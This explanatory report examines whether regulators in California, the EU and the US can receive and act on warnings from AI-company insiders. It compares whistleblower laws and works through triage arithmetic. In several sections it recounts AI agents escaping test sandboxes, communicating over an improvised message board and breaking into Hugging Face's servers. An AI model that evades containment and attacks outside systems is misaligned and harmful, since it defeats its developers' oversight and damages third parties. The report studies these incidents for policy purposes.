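# Whether Regulators Can Receive and Act on Reports from AI Insiders

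## What must happen between an insider's report and an official order

People who work at AI companies sometimes learn of dangers that nobody outside the company knows about. They can now report these dangers to public bodies, including the attorney general of California, the EU AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models) and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An insider here is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser with non-public knowledge of an AI developer's systems or conduct. The most important reports concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

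For an insider's report to change how a company behaves, officials have to read it, understand it, prove it and then use some legal power over the company. The question is whether they can do all this before a dangerous model reaches the public. A detailed test case comes from the summer of 2026, when experimental agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

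### What insiders can see

Insiders see a model and the results of the company's own tests months before the model goes on sale and anyone can test it. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after more than three years, had helped draft its framework for responding to risks and supervised the safety reports for twelve frontier releases, according to the Chinese newspaper report *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (新京报, 2026). A person in that job can compare what the tests found with what the company published.

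Some AI models are never sold, and outsiders cannot test them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market.

Insiders also know about incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At the end of September, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times coverage, had put the number of troubling episodes at OpenAI a little above ten. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but the gap is wide. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers, says OpenAI kept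 at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

The hardest facts to learn from outside a company are which safeguards the staff switched off or skipped, who objected, and what the managers answered. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but only OpenAI's records could show whose software was responsible.

### Five steps

Between the report and the order lie five steps.

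The first step is intake, where an agency has to receive the report and accept that the matter falls within its remit. A report sent to the wrong agency may go no further. The second step is triage, where the agency sorts reports by urgency, credibility and legal relevance. A sound report can fail at this step because it looks like many weak ones.

Next, someone with technical knowledge has to work out what the claim means and how serious it is. If an agent reached the internet during a test that should have kept it offline, for example, they must decide whether that was a minor fault in the set-up or the start of something worse. The answer may depend on logs that few people outside the company know how to read.

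Then the agency needs evidence that will stand up if the company disputes it, and most of that evidence is on the company's computers. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his investigative subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, largely with blog posts and other public information. The last step is the order, a binding decision that changes what the company does, such as an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it). An order requires a legal power that fits the facts and, often, a judge who agrees.

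An insider's report leads to an order only if all five steps happen, though not always in this order. Officials may demand documents before they understand the technical claim, and a company may fix a problem as soon as it hears that an official is asking. Agencies also open cases without an insider, after a newspaper story or a public admission.

The arithmetic is unkind. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a report gets through intake, *p*₂ the chance that a report which got through intake also gets through triage, and so on. The chance that the report ends in an order is the product:

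P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

The numbers in this table are invented. They illustrate the multiplication and do not estimate how any real agency performs.

| Step | Invented chance of passing this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Triage | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Technical assessment | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Evidence | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Order | 0.5 | 0.11 |

Each step in the table has at least even odds of success, yet only about one report in nine ends in an order. Each step would have to succeed about 87% of the time for half of reports to end in one. Improving any single step would still leave most reports without an order. A perfect intake system would raise the share that end in an order from 11% to just under 13%, and raising the last step's success rate from 50% to 90% would bring it to 20%.

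The product also leaves out time. If only three in ten of the successful cases finished before the harm occurred (again an invented figure), the chance of a timely order would fall to about 3%. More reports would help. Five independent reports, each with an 11% chance of leading to an order, would give about a 45% chance of at least one. The gain would be smaller if all five concerned the same company and went to the same agency, because they would not be independent. If nobody at the agency can read the logs, it will fail to understand all five.

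### Protecting the reporter and acting on the report

Most whistleblower laws forbid employers to fire or otherwise punish an employee for reporting, and give the employee a remedy if it happens. These protections against retaliation don't determine what an agency does with the report.

Public argument about OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about retaliation. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who allege that it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to the company, asking its chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, *Twenty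 House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, 2026).

Such a promise would help the people who report, but it would not oblige any official to read what they send. The lawmakers' one request that bears on action was also addressed to the company. They asked OpenAI, which had paused work on its most capable models, not to resume until someone independent was overseeing that work.

Legal protection affects how many reports reach the first step, because employees who expect to lose their jobs may never write one. It has little bearing on the other four steps, and an agency can still ignore an employee who has perfect legal protection.

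### Deployment and internal use

Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company. Internal use means running it inside the company for training, testing or daily work, whether or not the company ever releases it. The incidents of 2026 show why the release date, when the public first gets access to the model, can be too late a deadline for official action.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems in tests before deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Meta had told a model to hack into a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Anthropic traced three cases of its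 own to the same mistake.

A model under test can be more dangerous than the version the public gets because developers remove safeguards to learn what it can do at full strength. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company runs its cybersecurity tests without the filters that block high-risk requests in its products because the results help it decide which safeguards a release needs. Bonta describes the same practice as deliberately omitting or removing protections. The two sides agree on what OpenAI did but disagree on whether the test environment was safe enough for it.

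A regulator cannot use a power to block releases against a model that the developer never meant to release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one such model. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, for internal research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. On 8 July agents found a way out. They were stuck on test problems, some of which may have had no solution, and went looking for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded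 four private code repositories. According to Bonta's complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says that its monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, that its staff connected this with Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it told the public on 21 July. Bonta, however, writes that by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

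Bonta and OpenAI differ more sharply over whether the company should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

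OpenAI's own chronology supports part of Bonta's point. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. The company says the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, and acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

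### The employees' warnings

Even earlier, months before the attack, two employees reportedly e-mailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no new security measures followed. This account comes from a New York Times story whose reporters had seen the messages, reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The House Democrats repeated the account in their October letter and complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had left out the warnings. Their letter cites the Times, so it is not a second source. Pusateri responded to the story by saying that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal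 channels for them.

Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI employees had complained about the company's security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

All these warnings went to managers. The Times story, OpenAI's account and Constantin's description of the House letter mention no report to a regulator before the attack. One may exist, since a confidential report need not become public. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the victim, Hugging Face, went to its local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. This is the earliest known approach to any authority. Official steps directed at OpenAI came after the company's disclosure. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, according to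 MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

Suppose the two employees had also sent their e-mails to a regulator. The agency would first have had to decide that it had authority over the monitoring of unreleased models. At triage, officials would have seen a complaint about a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone. A member of the team that saw an agent reach the internet in late May could have reported a specific event, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even then, an outside assessor would have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's on-call staff, who had investigated the activity themselves, did not think serious enough to stop the run on 27 June. The assessor would also have needed OpenAI's logs, which contained the proof. Because there was no release to block, the order would have had to restrict testing inside the company, and it would have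 had to take effect before 11 July.

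## Who accepts reports from AI employees, and on what terms

The two OpenAI employees who warned their executives could, in principle, also have written to a public body. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 protects some employees of AI companies who tell the state's attorney general about dangers. The EU AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes tips about companies that mislead investors. These offices differ in whose reports they accept and on what subjects, and people who report can expect an answer by a fixed date only in Europe.

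### The attorney general of California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue in the previous year was above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to the Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

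That section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this includes. It could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model does) can be a critical safety incident. Read narrowly, it includes only the safety team, or only the members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to settle the question.

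The definition does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. It also does not mention former employees, such as David Robinson, who left OpenAI.

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The employee can also report a danger that breaks no law, and this is the new part. California's older whistleblower law protects only reports of unlawful conduct. But the danger must be "specific and substantial", and it must result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

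- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet in late May would have had trouble meeting this test. Evading the developer's control is on the list, but the team would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agent's behaviour pointed to a possible disaster on that scale. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this requirement will deter reports, because the harm from a new kind of risk is extremely hard to estimate. It also points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Cyberattacks of any size are also excluded if a human tells the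 model to carry them out.

Under SB 53, the employee may report to the attorney general, "a federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The law does not define "federal authority", and the term may exclude members of Congress. No federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so an employee reporting to one has to guess which will take the report. The law does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

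Reports to the attorney general can go through an existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to whichever government body seems appropriate. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so nobody can use that act to force their release. The exemption does not require officials to keep the reporter's name from each other. The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" a list of risks that covers trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security but omits risks to the employee.

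SB 53 does not require the attorney general to acknowledge a report, assess it by any date or tell the reporter what happened. It does require the office to produce a yearly summary, beginning on 1 January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about covered employees' reports. The summary need only cover reports that the office has reviewed, so it may not show how many are still waiting.

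Companies have stricter duties to reply than the attorney general does. A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company and must update the reporter every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share each report with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. If the two OpenAI employees had been covered and used such a channel, the company would have had to show their warnings to its directors within about three months. However, the Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

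Employees who are not covered can still rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 made this protection more useful by turning several safety promises into legal duties. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, and any employee can report that under section 1102.5.

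### Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 also requires companies to report on themselves, but to a different agency, California's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer must tell the Office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

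For these company reports, a critical safety incident is one of four things. The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injures nobody does not qualify on that ground, so the attack on Hugging Face would have to qualify on another, perhaps deception.

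Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, and nothing bars an insider from doing so. But the Office "shall review" reports from companies and only "may review" those from the public. SB 53 also does not list the Office among the recipients to whom a covered employee can safely report a danger that breaks no law. If the report concerns a breach of the law, section 1102.5 protects the employee because the Office is a government agency.

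### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The EU AI Office launched a whistleblowing tool on 24 November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. The Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, had advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source.

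The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act is open to more people than SB 53 protects. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's list: current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer officials' questions while remaining anonymous. This could matter a great deal for a technical report, because officials are likely to ask first what a log entry means.

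Reports should concern breaches of the AI Act by providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the Office supervises. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate and secure them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. An insider does not have to show that a breach could kill a minimum number of people. The Commission also invites information about other activities "that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

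Besides its whistleblower tool, the AI Office runs two complaint channels that require complainants to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. One is only for companies that build products on another company's model. The other, the general form, does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. Those articles contain the main duties of model providers, so an insider who used the general form to report a dangerous model would give up anonymity to send a complaint that the form excludes.

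*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the case is within its powers. The Office also promises to tell the reporter within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and the Office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying details with third parties. The Initiative adds that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

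People who used the tool in its first eight months had to rely on that confidentiality, because the Whistleblower Directive, the EU law against retaliation, did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. The AI Office began to enforce the act that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employer covered by the directive may not dismiss, demote or harass someone for reporting, and must prove that any such step had another cause. People whose work has no connection to EU law can use the tool but do not get this protection.

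In a guide for whistleblowers written before August 2026, Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive protects someone who reports a risk that comes only from a model's internal use. This bears directly on the OpenAI incidents because OpenAI was using the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack internally.

### Whether the directive's deadlines bind the AI Office

Article 11 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The AI Office's promises are so similar that a reader could easily mistake them for the same legal duty.

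The deadlines in the EU's whistleblower directive do not apply to the AI Office. Article 11 requires member states to make sure that their "competent authorities" meet the deadlines, and Article 5 defines a competent authority as a national one. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which is an EU institution. An explanatory note at the start of the directive supports this reading, saying that the directive should not affect the Commission's own channels and procedures for receiving reports. The note adds that people who use those channels should have the common minimum protection, which Article 6 provides on the same terms as for people who report to a national authority.

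Someone who writes to the AI Office therefore has rights against the employer but no right under the directive to an answer within three months, a deadline the Office set for itself. According to Koivula and Koch, a national authority's failure to respond within three months can allow the reporter to go public and keep legal protection. Silence from the AI Office may not have that effect, because the directive sets no deadline for it. The directive also protects people who go public at once if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent.

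A cautious insider could report to a national authority, which must meet the deadlines. Koivula and Koch thought this would probably give the strongest protection. But the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so the national authority would have to forward the report there, and the directive requires only that it do so within a reasonable time. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive reports about AI.

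### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC, the federal agency that protects investors, polices what companies tell buyers of their shares and other securities. A dangerous AI model becomes a matter for the SEC if the company deceives investors about it, not merely because the model is dangerous. For example, the company might tell investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities when it has skipped the tests.

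The best-known complaint to the SEC by AI insiders concerned their right to communicate with it. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024). Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that they argued OpenAI's employment agreements broke several laws and rules, including SEC Rule 21F-17(a). The rule bars both private and listed companies from impeding anyone's communication with the SEC about possible securities violations.

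In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, described four alleged faults in OpenAI's agreements with employees. The agreements banned employees from disparaging the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC. They also required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to keep the agreements themselves confidential, and to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

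The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and present employees of their right to report. They also asked the SEC to direct OpenAI to correct its "culture of secrecy". None of these requests would have required the SEC to examine a model or a safety test.

The accounts from that summer do not report an outcome. A month after the letter, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long interest in whistleblowers, asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have acted without announcing it.

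A stock market listing would give an insider more to report. A private company must not defraud the investors it sells shares to, but it does not have to publish regular accounts of its business. A listed company must file annual and quarterly reports, describe its main risks and disclose certain major events within days. An insider can compare these statements with what the company knows internally. Listing also adds protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor. The separate protection for people who write to the SEC applies whether or not the company is listed.

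The SEC accepts tips from anyone, including people outside the United States, and the law limits when the agency may reveal who sent them. A person who wants both anonymity and a reward must act through a lawyer. The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips each year and does not have to tell senders what it did with them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which must create a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents.

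Under New York's RAISE Act, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act exempts these reports from public disclosure, and the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2028. But the act contains no whistleblower protections. An early draft protected employees and contractors who reported safety risks, and legislators later removed that part. The office of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, believed that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

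The Institute for Law & AI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's older one, because it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. So an employee in New York may have better protection than one in California who does the same job but is not covered by SB 53. However, New York has no office with a duty to receive warnings about AI dangers before they become incidents.

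### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would extend protection across the whole country. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. Twenty-two groups have written to the chairman of the Senate committee that first received the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the bill was still with that committee on 5 June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

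The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security flaw that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. Listing these recipients would remove the doubt about who counts as a "federal authority".

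Under the bill, someone who lost a job for reporting could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, go to court. A successful claimant would get the job back with double the lost pay. The bill would not create an office to receive reports or require any agency to answer them. The SEC rule from the 2024 complaint protects only communications about securities, so the AI Whistleblower Initiative has proposed that the bill also ban contracts that discourage reporting, using that rule as a model.

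### An engineer outside the safety team

The table sets out the terms as they stand in December 2026, with the New York channel and the federal bill included for comparison.

| Destination | Whose reports have protection | Subject | Confidentiality | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Covered employees; other employees if they report a breach of law | Catastrophic danger or breach of SB 53; any breach of law | Covered employees' reports exempt from public-records requests; no duty of anonymity | None |
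| California Office of Emergency Services | Employees who report a breach of law | Critical safety incidents | Companies' reports exempt from public-records requests | None; need not review reports from the public |
| EU AI Office | People whose work relationship is under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Anonymous secure inbox | Three months, by its own promise |
| National authority in the EU | The same people | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Identity protected; anonymous reports depend on the country | Three months, or six, by law |
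| SEC | People who report possible securities violations | Deception of investors and other securities violations | Identity protected by law; anonymous tips possible | None |
| New York's RAISE office (from 2027) | None under the act; general labour law applies | Critical safety incidents | Exempt from public disclosure | None |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, failure to respond to a serious danger | No new rule | None |

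Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers that a large frontier developer uses to train its models. She sees a test result in which an unreleased model gave expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The company has not lied about the model and has followed its published framework. The result alarms her, but as far as she knows, nobody has broken a law.

The subject of her report fits SB 53, since the law's list of catastrophic risks includes help with a biological weapon, though the company could argue that a model kept inside its own systems poses no "specific and substantial danger". It would be harder to establish that she is a covered employee, but a court might find that she is if her work includes protecting the model's weights from theft. Otherwise she would have only section 1102.5, which would not protect her because it covers reports of legal violations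 and she cannot report one. She could still write to the attorney general, but the company could fire her for it without violating either provision. Her letter would also fall outside SB 53's public-records exemption and its yearly summary, because both apply only to reports from covered employees.

The Office of Emergency Services collects reports of incidents, and no incident has occurred. The SEC would have no reason to act unless the company had told investors something that the test result contradicts. If the employee lived in New York, the state's general labour law might protect her. The federal bill would protect her anywhere in the country if she reasonably believed the company had failed to respond properly to the danger.

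An employee could report anonymously to the AI Office, which would tell her within fourteen working days whether it could take the case. If she had a California contract and the company identified her, she would have no EU protection. An engineer in Paris with a French contract would be in a better position. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, even if the conduct is lawful, and it covers breaches that have not yet happened but are very likely. A plan to release the model without safeguards could qualify. If the company planned to keep the model for internal use, the engineer would face the uncertainty that Koivula and Koch describe.

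In San Francisco, her safest course may be to tell a colleague on the safety team who is clearly a covered employee and could take the matter to the attorney general, if that colleague is willing to run the risk. Her other option is to find out whether the company followed its framework. If the framework required senior managers to review such a result and they never did, she could report a breach of SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect her whatever her job. Any record of that review would probably be in the safety team's files, which she may have no right to open.

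## How agencies sort large numbers of tips and technical claims

After an agency accepts a report, it must decide whether to look into it and how soon. The SEC's process is the best documented publicly. The SEC counts its tips, publishes a yearly report on its whistleblower programme, and has had several of its failures investigated by its inspector general.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). This was a record, nearly 19% above the year before. Its whistleblower programme, which pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties, received about 27,000 tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

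Two people sent about 12,000 of those 27,000 tips, or 44%. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, when the total was about 24,980, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Excluding their tips, the number rose by more than a third, from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, while the published total rose by 8%. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it barred five in fiscal year 2025. But it can't use that power against someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims a reward.

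The SEC's staff shrank as tips increased, and Outten & Golden, another law firm for whistleblowers, puts the fall in headcount that year at 17%. The report for fiscal year 2026 came out on 16 November 2026, and Smoak (2026) says in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that it gives few details. The SEC report lists 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million. Awards follow penalties, which often come years after the tip, so they are weak evidence of how well the staff are sorting tips now.

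### From the tip to an investigating team

The SEC collects tips in one database, the Tips, Complaints and Referrals system. The Office of Market Intelligence, part of the SEC's enforcement division, evaluates them. According to the National Law Review, at least two attorneys evaluate each submission, and those that are specific, credible and timely go to staff for further work. If a tip warrants a deeper investigation, the office assigns it to a regional office, a specialist unit or a group at headquarters. The SEC contacts the sender if it needs more information.

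A rough calculation suggests that few tips lead to a case. The SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), and Orrick counts another 1,095 matters that the agency investigated and closed without action. Together, that is about one finished matter for every 35 tips. The true ratio could be quite different, since many cases start without a tip, several tips can concern the same company, and an investigation that ended in 2025 may have begun years earlier.

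The database is useful only if officials enter tips into it. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Findings Related to the Former SEC Ombudsman* (2022) describes an official who failed to enter tips as agency policy required and then misrepresented the facts in a written response to the inspector general's office.

Even a tip in the database may not reach the investigators who need it. *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*, published by Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers, describes someone who filed a tip correctly and later claimed a reward when the SEC brought a case on the same subject. The SEC refused, saying its staff had not reviewed the tip. The claimant argued that the overlap between the tip and the case showed the staff had used it, and that the enforcement manual required them to search the database before opening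 the case. If the SEC's account is right, its investigators built the case without reading a relevant tip in the agency's database.

### The Madoff tips

The SEC created its Office of Market Intelligence after failing to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. The enforcement director announced the office in August 2009 and made it responsible for carrying out the inspector general's recommendations on tips, according to Compliance Week.

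Until his arrest in December 2008, the New York broker Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Harry Markopolos, an options specialist at a Boston investment firm, had been warning the SEC since May 2000. His employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, and he had concluded that it could not produce the returns Madoff reported.

Markopolos took his first complaint to the SEC's Boston office. An official there said he had passed it to the New York office, which was responsible for Madoff's firm, but the inspector general found no evidence that he had. When Markopolos tried again in 2001, Boston did forward the complaint, but New York decided within about a day not to pursue it. In 2005, he sent a much longer document, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, that listed about thirty warning signs.

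Madoff claimed to protect his clients' shares against losses with options on a stock index, but Markopolos calculated that too few of these options existed to protect the sums Madoff managed. Someone who knew the options market could have checked the calculation against published figures.

Staff in Boston took the 2005 complaint seriously and urged their New York colleagues to act. The New York enforcement staff who received it had little experience with this kind of fraud and doubted the complaint almost from the start, noting that Markopolos was neither an insider at Madoff's firm nor an investor who had lost money. They spent much of their inquiry on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He registered, and they later closed the case without checking his claimed trades against an independent firm's records.

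The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found that detailed complaints had given the SEC "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation. It found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff had influenced the staff.

Officials could not dismiss an AI insider as an outsider, as they did Markopolos, but they could still repeat the New York staff's mistake. The staff did not grasp the decisive technical point, so they investigated a legal question they did understand. A lawyer who receives a report about a model's test results might similarly end up checking whether the company had published the right document.

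### A worked example of false alarms

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 20 are serious. A reviewer flags 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

Serious reports flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18

Other reports flagged: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499

Share of flagged reports that are serious: 18 ÷ (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5%

The reviewer has reduced 10,000 reports to 517 and missed only two of the 20 serious ones. Yet only about one flagged report in 29 is serious, because the reviewer flagged 18 serious reports along with 5% of the 9,980 others, which is 499 false alarms. Investigators who receive the flagged reports will learn that they are usually false alarms, and may start to treat the 18 serious ones the same way.

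The effect of a second reader depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. Suppose the second is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Reports flagged | Serious reports flagged | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 517 | 18 | 2 |
| Both readers must flag the report | 41 | 16 | 4 |
| Either reader can flag the report | 993 | 20 | 0 |

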